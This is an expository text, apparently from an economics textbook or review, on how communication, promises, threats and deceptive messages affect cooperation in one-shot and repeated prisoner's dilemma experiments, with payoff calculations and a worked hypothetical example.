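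The same paper attributes the difference to norms. In its second experiment, one person sent a message about the game and the other received it. Sending a message made people think more about fairness, while receiving a cooperative one made them think more about trust, and both increased cooperation. So talking about the game may remind people how they ought to behave, even if they learn nothing new about their partner.

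*Encouraging cooperation* describes an attempt to separate the effect of promises from that of group solidarity by having people discuss something other than the game. Grouping people on a trivial basis created some solidarity, but its effect was fairly weak. Discussing an unrelated task increased cooperation when people had to coordinate and the result mattered. Practice in working together seems to have prompted cooperative norms that carried over to the game.

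He and colleagues argue that a ban on talking about the game rules out too much, because it prevents people from discussing what would be fair, which could help them judge each other. Their own ban covered only statements that could turn into lies, so a player could still say that mutual cooperation would be best for both. But allowing such statements makes their result harder to interpret. If one player says that it would be unfair to take advantage of someone, the other may become more confident in her or may feel more obliged to be fair. The increase after talk without promises could come from either effect.

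For communication to increase cooperation, people may also need to use their own words. Research cited by He and colleagues found that simple, restricted promises had much less effect than free messages. In *When words fail*, Spencer and Russell (2025) even found about 20 per cent more cooperation without communication than with it, in a ten-round game where players could communicate only by choosing from four fixed options.

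### Why keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

Economists disagree about why people keep their word in these games. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) argues that people feel guilty about letting down someone's expectations. A promise raises the listener's expectations, so breaking it causes more guilt. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) argues that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the listener expects.

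The payoffs in the Amsterdam experiment show how these explanations differ. Suppose Priya has promised to cooperate, her partner cooperates, and the partner thinks there is a probability q that Priya will too. The partner then expects to earn €8q on average, but will get nothing if Priya defects. If Priya feels guilt worth g euros for every euro of disappointment she causes, defecting costs her 8qg in guilt and earns her €4 more. She keeps her promise if

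8qg ≥ 4, or g ≥ 1/(2q).

If her partner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she will cooperate, g must be at least 1 for her to cooperate. If her promise raises her partner's estimate to 80 per cent, a g of 0.625 is enough. A person who simply dislikes breaking promises keeps hers if doing so is worth at least €4 to her, whatever her partner expects.

People may keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing others or because they dislike breaking their word. These explanations usually predict the same behaviour, because a promise also raises the listener's expectations. Vanberg separated them by giving some people a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The decision-maker could see whether the new partner had received a promise from someone else, but the new partner did not know about the switch, so one who had received a promise still expected to be treated well.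 If guilt were the main reason, decision-makers should have treated these partners better than partners who had received no promise. They did not, but people who kept their original partner did tend to honour their own promises. This favours a dislike of breaking one's word, at least in that game, although guilt may still matter elsewhere.

Alternatively, promises may mostly reveal who was going to cooperate anyway. In an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters (2014), described by He and colleagues, one player decided whether to reward another's trust. Some people wrote promises that they knew the experimenters had not delivered, and tended to keep them anyway. People who had exchanged only irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy overall. Ismayilov and Potters conclude that trustworthy people are more likely to make promises, rather than that promises make people trustworthy.

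Selection of this kind could explain why people in Amsterdam who promised to cooperate did so much more often than people who made no promise. But it cannot explain why cooperation was 34 points higher when promises were allowed, since He and colleagues assigned the conditions at random. Allowing promises must have changed some people's behaviour, either because they made a promise or because they heard one.

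### Can people tell who will defect?

In another study from 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested whether students could predict each other's choices after talking in groups of three for 30 minutes. The students knew that a one-shot game would follow, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. Their predictions were still better than chance. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of the 1993 study and two others. Their first experiment showed no sign that people could predict choices, but their second and third did.

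Across all six experiments, the odds that a player would predict cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who cooperated as for one who defected. This is a small effect. Suppose 60 per cent of people cooperate, and players predict cooperation for 60 per cent of those who defect. With an odds ratio of 2.19, they would predict it for about 77 per cent of those who cooperate. Their predictions of cooperation would then be right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if they predicted it for everyone. The estimate is also uncertain (confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), and the results varied a good deal between experiments.

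Sparks and colleagues also found that players predicted cooperation too often. They suggest that people may do so because trusting a defector once does less harm than missing a good long-term partner. A one-shot game offers no long-term partner, so such a bias would be another habit carried over from ordinary life.

Promises may explain much of the accuracy of participants' beliefs. In Amsterdam, after free talk, participants rated the chance of cooperation 37 percentage points higher for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected. The difference was 16 points and not quite significant after talk without promises, and 2 points after a silent meeting. Partners' choices were also clearly related only after free talk. People may have learned more from what their partner promised than from the partner's face, manner or character.

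People who don't know a game is coming have no reason to make promises about it. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three, and only then told them that they would play a one-shot game with each of the others. Players cooperated in 66 per cent of their choices. They guessed correctly whether a partner had cooperated with them 109 times out of 206, when chance alone would have given 108. Among those who had made the same choice themselves, players also made the mistake of expecting cooperation more often from people who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring callousness and manipulation. Manson and colleagues take this as support for the view that such people can come across as charming.

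In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell found that defectors could be more attractive partners than cooperators. Groups of 14 students sat in full view of each other, seven on each side. They first played five games with anonymous, randomly assigned partners. In later games, students on one side could choose partners from the other. The result surprised Myagkov and Orbell, so they repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

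| Behaviour in the first five games | Not chosen by anyone | Chosen by more than one person |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperated | 7% and 8% | 18% and 22% |
| Cooperated more than twice | 23% and 21% | 12% and 3% |

Each cell gives the results of the two experiments in order. When the researchers auctioned the right to play with particular partners, students also tended to bid more for those who had never cooperated. Myagkov and Orbell conclude that defectors were better at seeming cooperative than their potential victims were at seeing through them.

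Only 13 students in one experiment and 14 in the other had cooperated more than twice, so a few people could have produced these differences. The students were also choosing from across a room, whereas in the experiments that found some accuracy, partners talked directly to each other. The defectors may have attracted people by their appearance or confidence without trying to deceive anyone. But even after a direct conversation, a player who expects cooperation can easily be wrong about her partner, who may have been planning to defect all along. Her own cooperation then shows that she trusted the partner or felt bound by her word.

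## What changes when players can talk in a repeated game?

Before a repeated game, Tom can promise to cooperate as long as his partner does and threaten to defect for good if she ever defects. If she believes him, she has a reason to cooperate in the first round even if she is selfish. Talk can therefore strengthen the strategic motive, in addition to having the effects that He and colleagues found in one-shot games.

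### How sure does a selfish player need to be?

Even when δ is above δ*, a selfish player may defect because she isn't sure that her partner will use grim trigger. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, calculates how much difference it makes if talking reassures her. Suppose she thinks her partner will use grim trigger with probability p and will otherwise always defect. She should cooperate if δ is at least

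[p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)] / [p(T − P) + (1 − p)(P − S)].

When p is 1, S drops out and the formula reduces to δ*. When p is 1/2, the formula gives the level at which cooperation is what Dal Bó and Fréchette call risk dominant. Andres proposes using 1/2 for players who cannot talk and a higher value below 1, such as 0.9, for players who can.

In an experiment at the University of Potsdam, 132 students each played five games with different partners. The continuation probability was 0.75, and some students could chat for 60 seconds before the first round. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 90, P = 80 and either S = 70 or S = 0. The third column of the table uses p = 1/2 without a chat and p = 0.9 with one.

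| S | Chat | Lowest δ at which a selfish player cooperates | Average belief that the partner would cooperate (first game) | First-round cooperation (all games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | No | 0.67 | 55% | 51% |
| 70 | Yes | 0.53 | 82% | 97% |
| 0 | No | 0.90 | 35% | 22% |
| 0 | Yes | 0.65 | 85% | 78% |

With S = 0, selfish players should cooperate if they can talk and defect if they cannot, because the threshold without talk, 0.90, is above the actual δ of 0.75. Cooperation did rise steeply with talk, but players still seem to have had some doubt about each other. If they had been certain, S would not have affected a selfish player's choice, because δ* is 0.5 in all four conditions. Yet among those who chatted, first-round cooperation was 19 percentage points lower when S was 0. This gap appeared only with experience. In the first game, the rates were 90 and 87 per cent.

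The formula probably leaves out some reasons for cooperating. With S = 0, a selfish player needs p to be at least 0.8 to cooperate. In the last game, players who had chatted put the chance that their partner would cooperate at 69 per cent on average, but 70 per cent of them cooperated. Beliefs varied widely, so many of those who cooperated may have put the chance at 80 per cent or more. Others may have cooperated because they had promised to, or because they cared about their partner.

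Vespa and colleagues found that talking does not always increase cooperation. In one version of their game, selfish players could sustain cooperation, but it was so risky that the cooperation rate in later rounds was below 1 per cent. When players could exchange free messages beforehand, 95 per cent cooperated in the first round and the rate in later rounds was 80 per cent. The researchers then changed the continuation probability so that cooperation was at best barely sustainable, and the benefit of talking disappeared. This suggests that talking had helped mainly by letting players agree on a plan that was in everyone's interest. It must also help in some other way, because free talk raised cooperation in the Amsterdam one-shot game too.

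### Talking once or talking every round

An agreement is harder to maintain when players can't be sure what their partner did. Dvorak and Fehrler studied this problem in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2018), with 458 participants at the University of Konstanz. After each choice, the computer sent the partner a signal about that choice. The signal was wrong one time in ten, and the partner's earnings depended on it. Some players also saw their partner's actual choice. A second group saw the signals about both players but not the partner's actual choice. A third group saw only the signal about their partner, so they did not know whether they appeared to have defected.

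Some pairs could not talk, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and others could also chat before every later round. After each round, the game had a 0.8 probability of continuing. The table shows first-round cooperation in the last three of seven games.

| What players saw | No talk | Talk before the first round | Talk before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual choice | 38% | 98% | 100% |
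| Both signals | 28% | 92% | 97% |
| Only the signal about the partner | 43% | 96% | 98% |

When more than nine in ten players open with cooperation, the first move hardly helps to tell selfish players from prosocial ones. It also gives little indication of whether cooperation will last. Among players who saw only signals of their partner's choices and could talk just once, cooperation fell by 31 to 35 percentage points over 11 rounds. Among those who could keep talking, it fell by no more than 8 points. Many of them used the later chats to tell their partner truthfully what signal they had received, which helped pairs recover from an accidental "defection". Players who saw their partner's actual choices needed this less, and their cooperation fell by only 10 points after a single conversation.

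### What a threat adds

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, analysed what players said to each other. Their game represents two firms setting prices over two periods, with each player choosing High, Medium or Low in each period. If both choose High in the first period, each earns 60, but a player who chooses Medium against High earns 114. In the second period, which stands for the rest of a longer relationship, each player earns 120 if both choose High, 90 if both choose Medium and 30 if both choose Low. All three of these outcomes are equilibria.

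A player who agrees to High and then chooses Medium gains 54 points in the first period. If both players then choose Low in the second period, she earns 30 instead of 120, and this loss of 90 is larger than her gain. If they choose Medium instead, she loses only 30 and still comes out ahead. Therefore, only a threat to choose Low gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

Students at Case Western Reserve University played 20 of these games with changing partners. Nobody could talk in the first ten, and by the tenth only 4 per cent chose High in the first period. Some groups could communicate in the remaining games. In the last game, 72 per cent of players who could chat freely before the first period chose High. Almost none did if they could only pick a first-period proposal from a menu, and 12 per cent did if the menu also allowed threats.

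Among players who could chat freely before the game, receiving an explicit threat to choose Low made a player 26 percentage points less likely to break an agreement to choose High. Players who sent such a threat were 40 points less likely to break one, and those who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely, though these differences may partly reflect the kind of person who sends each message. Receiving a promise had no significant effect. This makes sense if players are selfish, because a selfish player has a reason to choose Low against a partner who is certain to choose High, unless that partner is also prepared to punish.

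Threats do not explain why cooperation jumped as soon as players could chat, since players received only four in the first two games with chat. Threats became more common later, as cooperation recovered from a decline. Players threatened punishment even more often when they used the menu that allowed threats, but 90 per cent of these threats were to choose Medium, which was too mild to deter cheating.

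Another group could also chat between the two periods. In theory this should destroy cooperation. Once one player has cheated, both would earn more by agreeing on High than by carrying out the punishment, so a selfish player would not fear the threat. Players did often forgive cheating in this way, yet High was more common in this group than in any other. Cooper and Kühn attribute this to scolding. When a partner cheated, players rebuked them 73 per cent of the time.

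A player who cooperates to avoid a rebuke is acting strategically, because she is trying to avoid retaliation, but a player who cared only about money would ignore that risk. Not every player feared a rebuke. Of the 76 players, 20 were rebuked at least once. These 20 broke about half of their agreements and cheated slightly more often after a rebuke than before.

### Messages that fail or do harm

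Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, tested a much simpler kind of message. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played a game with random errors, as in the earlier experiment by Dreber and colleagues. In half the sessions, players also had to tell their partner which action they had chosen, though they could lie. They sent the message at the same time as they made their choice, so the first message could not influence the partner's first move.

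When cooperating gave the partner twice what it cost, first-round cooperation was 47 per cent without messages and 60 per cent with them. When it gave only 1.5 times the cost, the rate was 39 per cent without messages and 28 per cent with them, though this difference was only marginally significant. Players had not yet read any messages from their partner, so the differences must have come from how they expected messages to work later in the game.

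Players mainly used messages to explain apparent defections, and most of these explanations were false. When a player appeared to defect but claimed to have cooperated, the claim was true 24 per cent of the time at the higher return and 8 per cent at the lower one. Partners responded to such claims with openly declared cooperation 33 per cent of the time at the higher return and 14 per cent at the lower one. Arechar and colleagues suggest that a claim of good intentions is not credible when selfish players have no reason to cooperate, and that the messages may have made players more suspicious. The same kind of message can therefore raise or lower first-round cooperation, depending on the payoffs.

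Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011), in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, found that even a promise with a penalty attached can do harm. Players in groups of four each met a random, anonymous member of their group in every round, and everyone could see how many members had cooperated in the past. The payoffs were T = 30, R = 25, P = 10 and S = 5, and δ was 0.95, far above the critical value of 0.25.

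| Form of communication | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 70.5% |
| One message before every round | 78.0% |
| Messages that players could revise, every four rounds | 76.5% |
| A pledge with a possible penalty, every four rounds | 65.0% |
| Free chat, every four rounds | 100% |

In the second and third conditions, players announced that they would cooperate, would defect or were not sure. These messages were followed by slightly more cooperation in the first round, but cooperation over whole games did not rise significantly. Some players used the messages to deceive. With one message before every round, there were 124 cases in which a player announced cooperation and saw all three others do the same. In 52 of these cases, the player defected immediately afterwards at least once in that game.

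The pledge was meant to solve this problem. Any player could give up 1 point to have the computer compare everyone's choices with their latest announcements, and anyone whose choice did not match lost 10 points. Defecting gains only 5 points in a round, so a player who had pledged to cooperate and expected a check would do better to keep her word. Players who pledged kept their word 89 per cent of the time.

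The pledge weakened the threat of retaliation because, for four rounds, a player who had made one could not retaliate against a defector without risking the penalty for breaking it. A player who had announced "not sure" could exploit her and pay for the checks that kept her cooperating. Defectors requested 55 per cent of all checks, and many players chose "not sure" rather than pledge.

The perfect cooperation rate with free chat comes from a single session of 20 people, who played in 25 different groups. Every group discussed how to cooperate, but only 40 per cent discussed how to punish a defector. Camera and colleagues conclude that players can reach full cooperation without spelling out their threats. In this game, retaliation meant defecting, which players could have thought of for themselves. In Cooper and Kühn's pricing game, an effective punishment required a particular choice that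 players might not have expected unless someone mentioned it.

### A hypothetical experiment with and without talk

An experiment could have some people play a one-shot game and others a repeated game, and let half of each group talk first. In a hypothetical example, 50 per cent of players are selfish, 40 per cent are conditional cooperators and 10 per cent cooperate unconditionally, so half are prosocial. The payoffs are the same as before: T = 1000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0. In the repeated game, δ is 0.5, which is above the δ* of 0.31. Conditional cooperators get the same warm-glow bonus as Priya, 250 points.

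The example also needs some assumptions about beliefs and talk:

- In the silent one-shot game, players are pessimistic and expect only 10 per cent of others to cooperate.
- A conversation reveals the partner's type perfectly, two conditional cooperators who recognise each other both cooperate, and nobody feels bound by a promise.
- In the repeated game, pairs who talk agree to use grim trigger, and each player believes that the other will carry out the threat.

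| First-round cooperation | Silent | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 10% | 30% |
| Repeated game | 10%, 50% or 100% | 100% |

In the one-shot game without talk, only unconditional cooperators cooperate. When players can talk first, the 40% who are conditional cooperators also cooperate if their partner is prosocial. Half of all players are prosocial, so the cooperation rate rises by 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points. Selfish players still defect in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game with talk, the threat of retaliation gives them a reason to cooperate, and everyone cooperates in the first round.

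When players cannot talk, the repeated game has three possible results, depending on how much cooperation they expect. By the earlier calculation, a prosocial player (a conditional cooperator) cooperates if the chance of meeting a grim trigger player is at least about 12 per cent, and a selfish player does so if it is at least 58 per cent. If everyone expects 10 per cent of others to cooperate, nobody cooperates. If everyone expects 50 per cent, only the prosocial players cooperate, and if everyone expects 100 per cent, all players do. The cooperation rate in the second case matches the share of prosocial players, but an experimenter who saw that rate could not tell that it did.

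When players can talk, subtracting the one-shot cooperation rate from the repeated-game rate still does not give the share of selfish players. Repetition raises cooperation by 70 percentage points, but only 50 per cent of players are selfish. The other 20 points come from conditional cooperators with selfish partners.

The rate of 100 per cent also requires unconditional cooperators to retaliate in the repeated game, or at least to convince their partners that they would. If they never retaliate and selfish players recognise them, selfish players will defect against them. One player in 20 is selfish and paired with an unconditional cooperator, so the rate falls to 95 per cent.

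Promise-keeping would change the one-shot figure more. Suppose everyone promises to cooperate, and a share k of selfish players keep their word whatever their partner does. If conditional cooperators recognise these players and cooperate with them, but defect against anyone they expect to defect, the cooperation rate is 30 + 70k per cent. That is 65 per cent if half of selfish players keep their word, and about 89 per cent if 84 per cent do, as among the selfish people who made promises in Amsterdam.

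Promise-keeping cannot raise cooperation in the repeated game with talk, because the rate is already 100 per cent. It could matter if δ were below δ*, where threats alone cannot make selfish players cooperate. Kartal and Müller predict that talk will increase cooperation in such a game if many people are averse to lying. Vespa and colleagues' result suggests that this doesn't always happen.

The experimenter can find the correct share of prosocial players by asking second movers in a one-shot game without communication how they would respond to cooperation. Selfish players would defect and both kinds of prosocial player would cooperate, so the measured share would be 50 per cent. But if R were 700 instead of 800, returning cooperation would mean giving up 300 points, more than a conditional cooperator's bonus of 250, so only the 10 per cent who cooperate unconditionally would do it.
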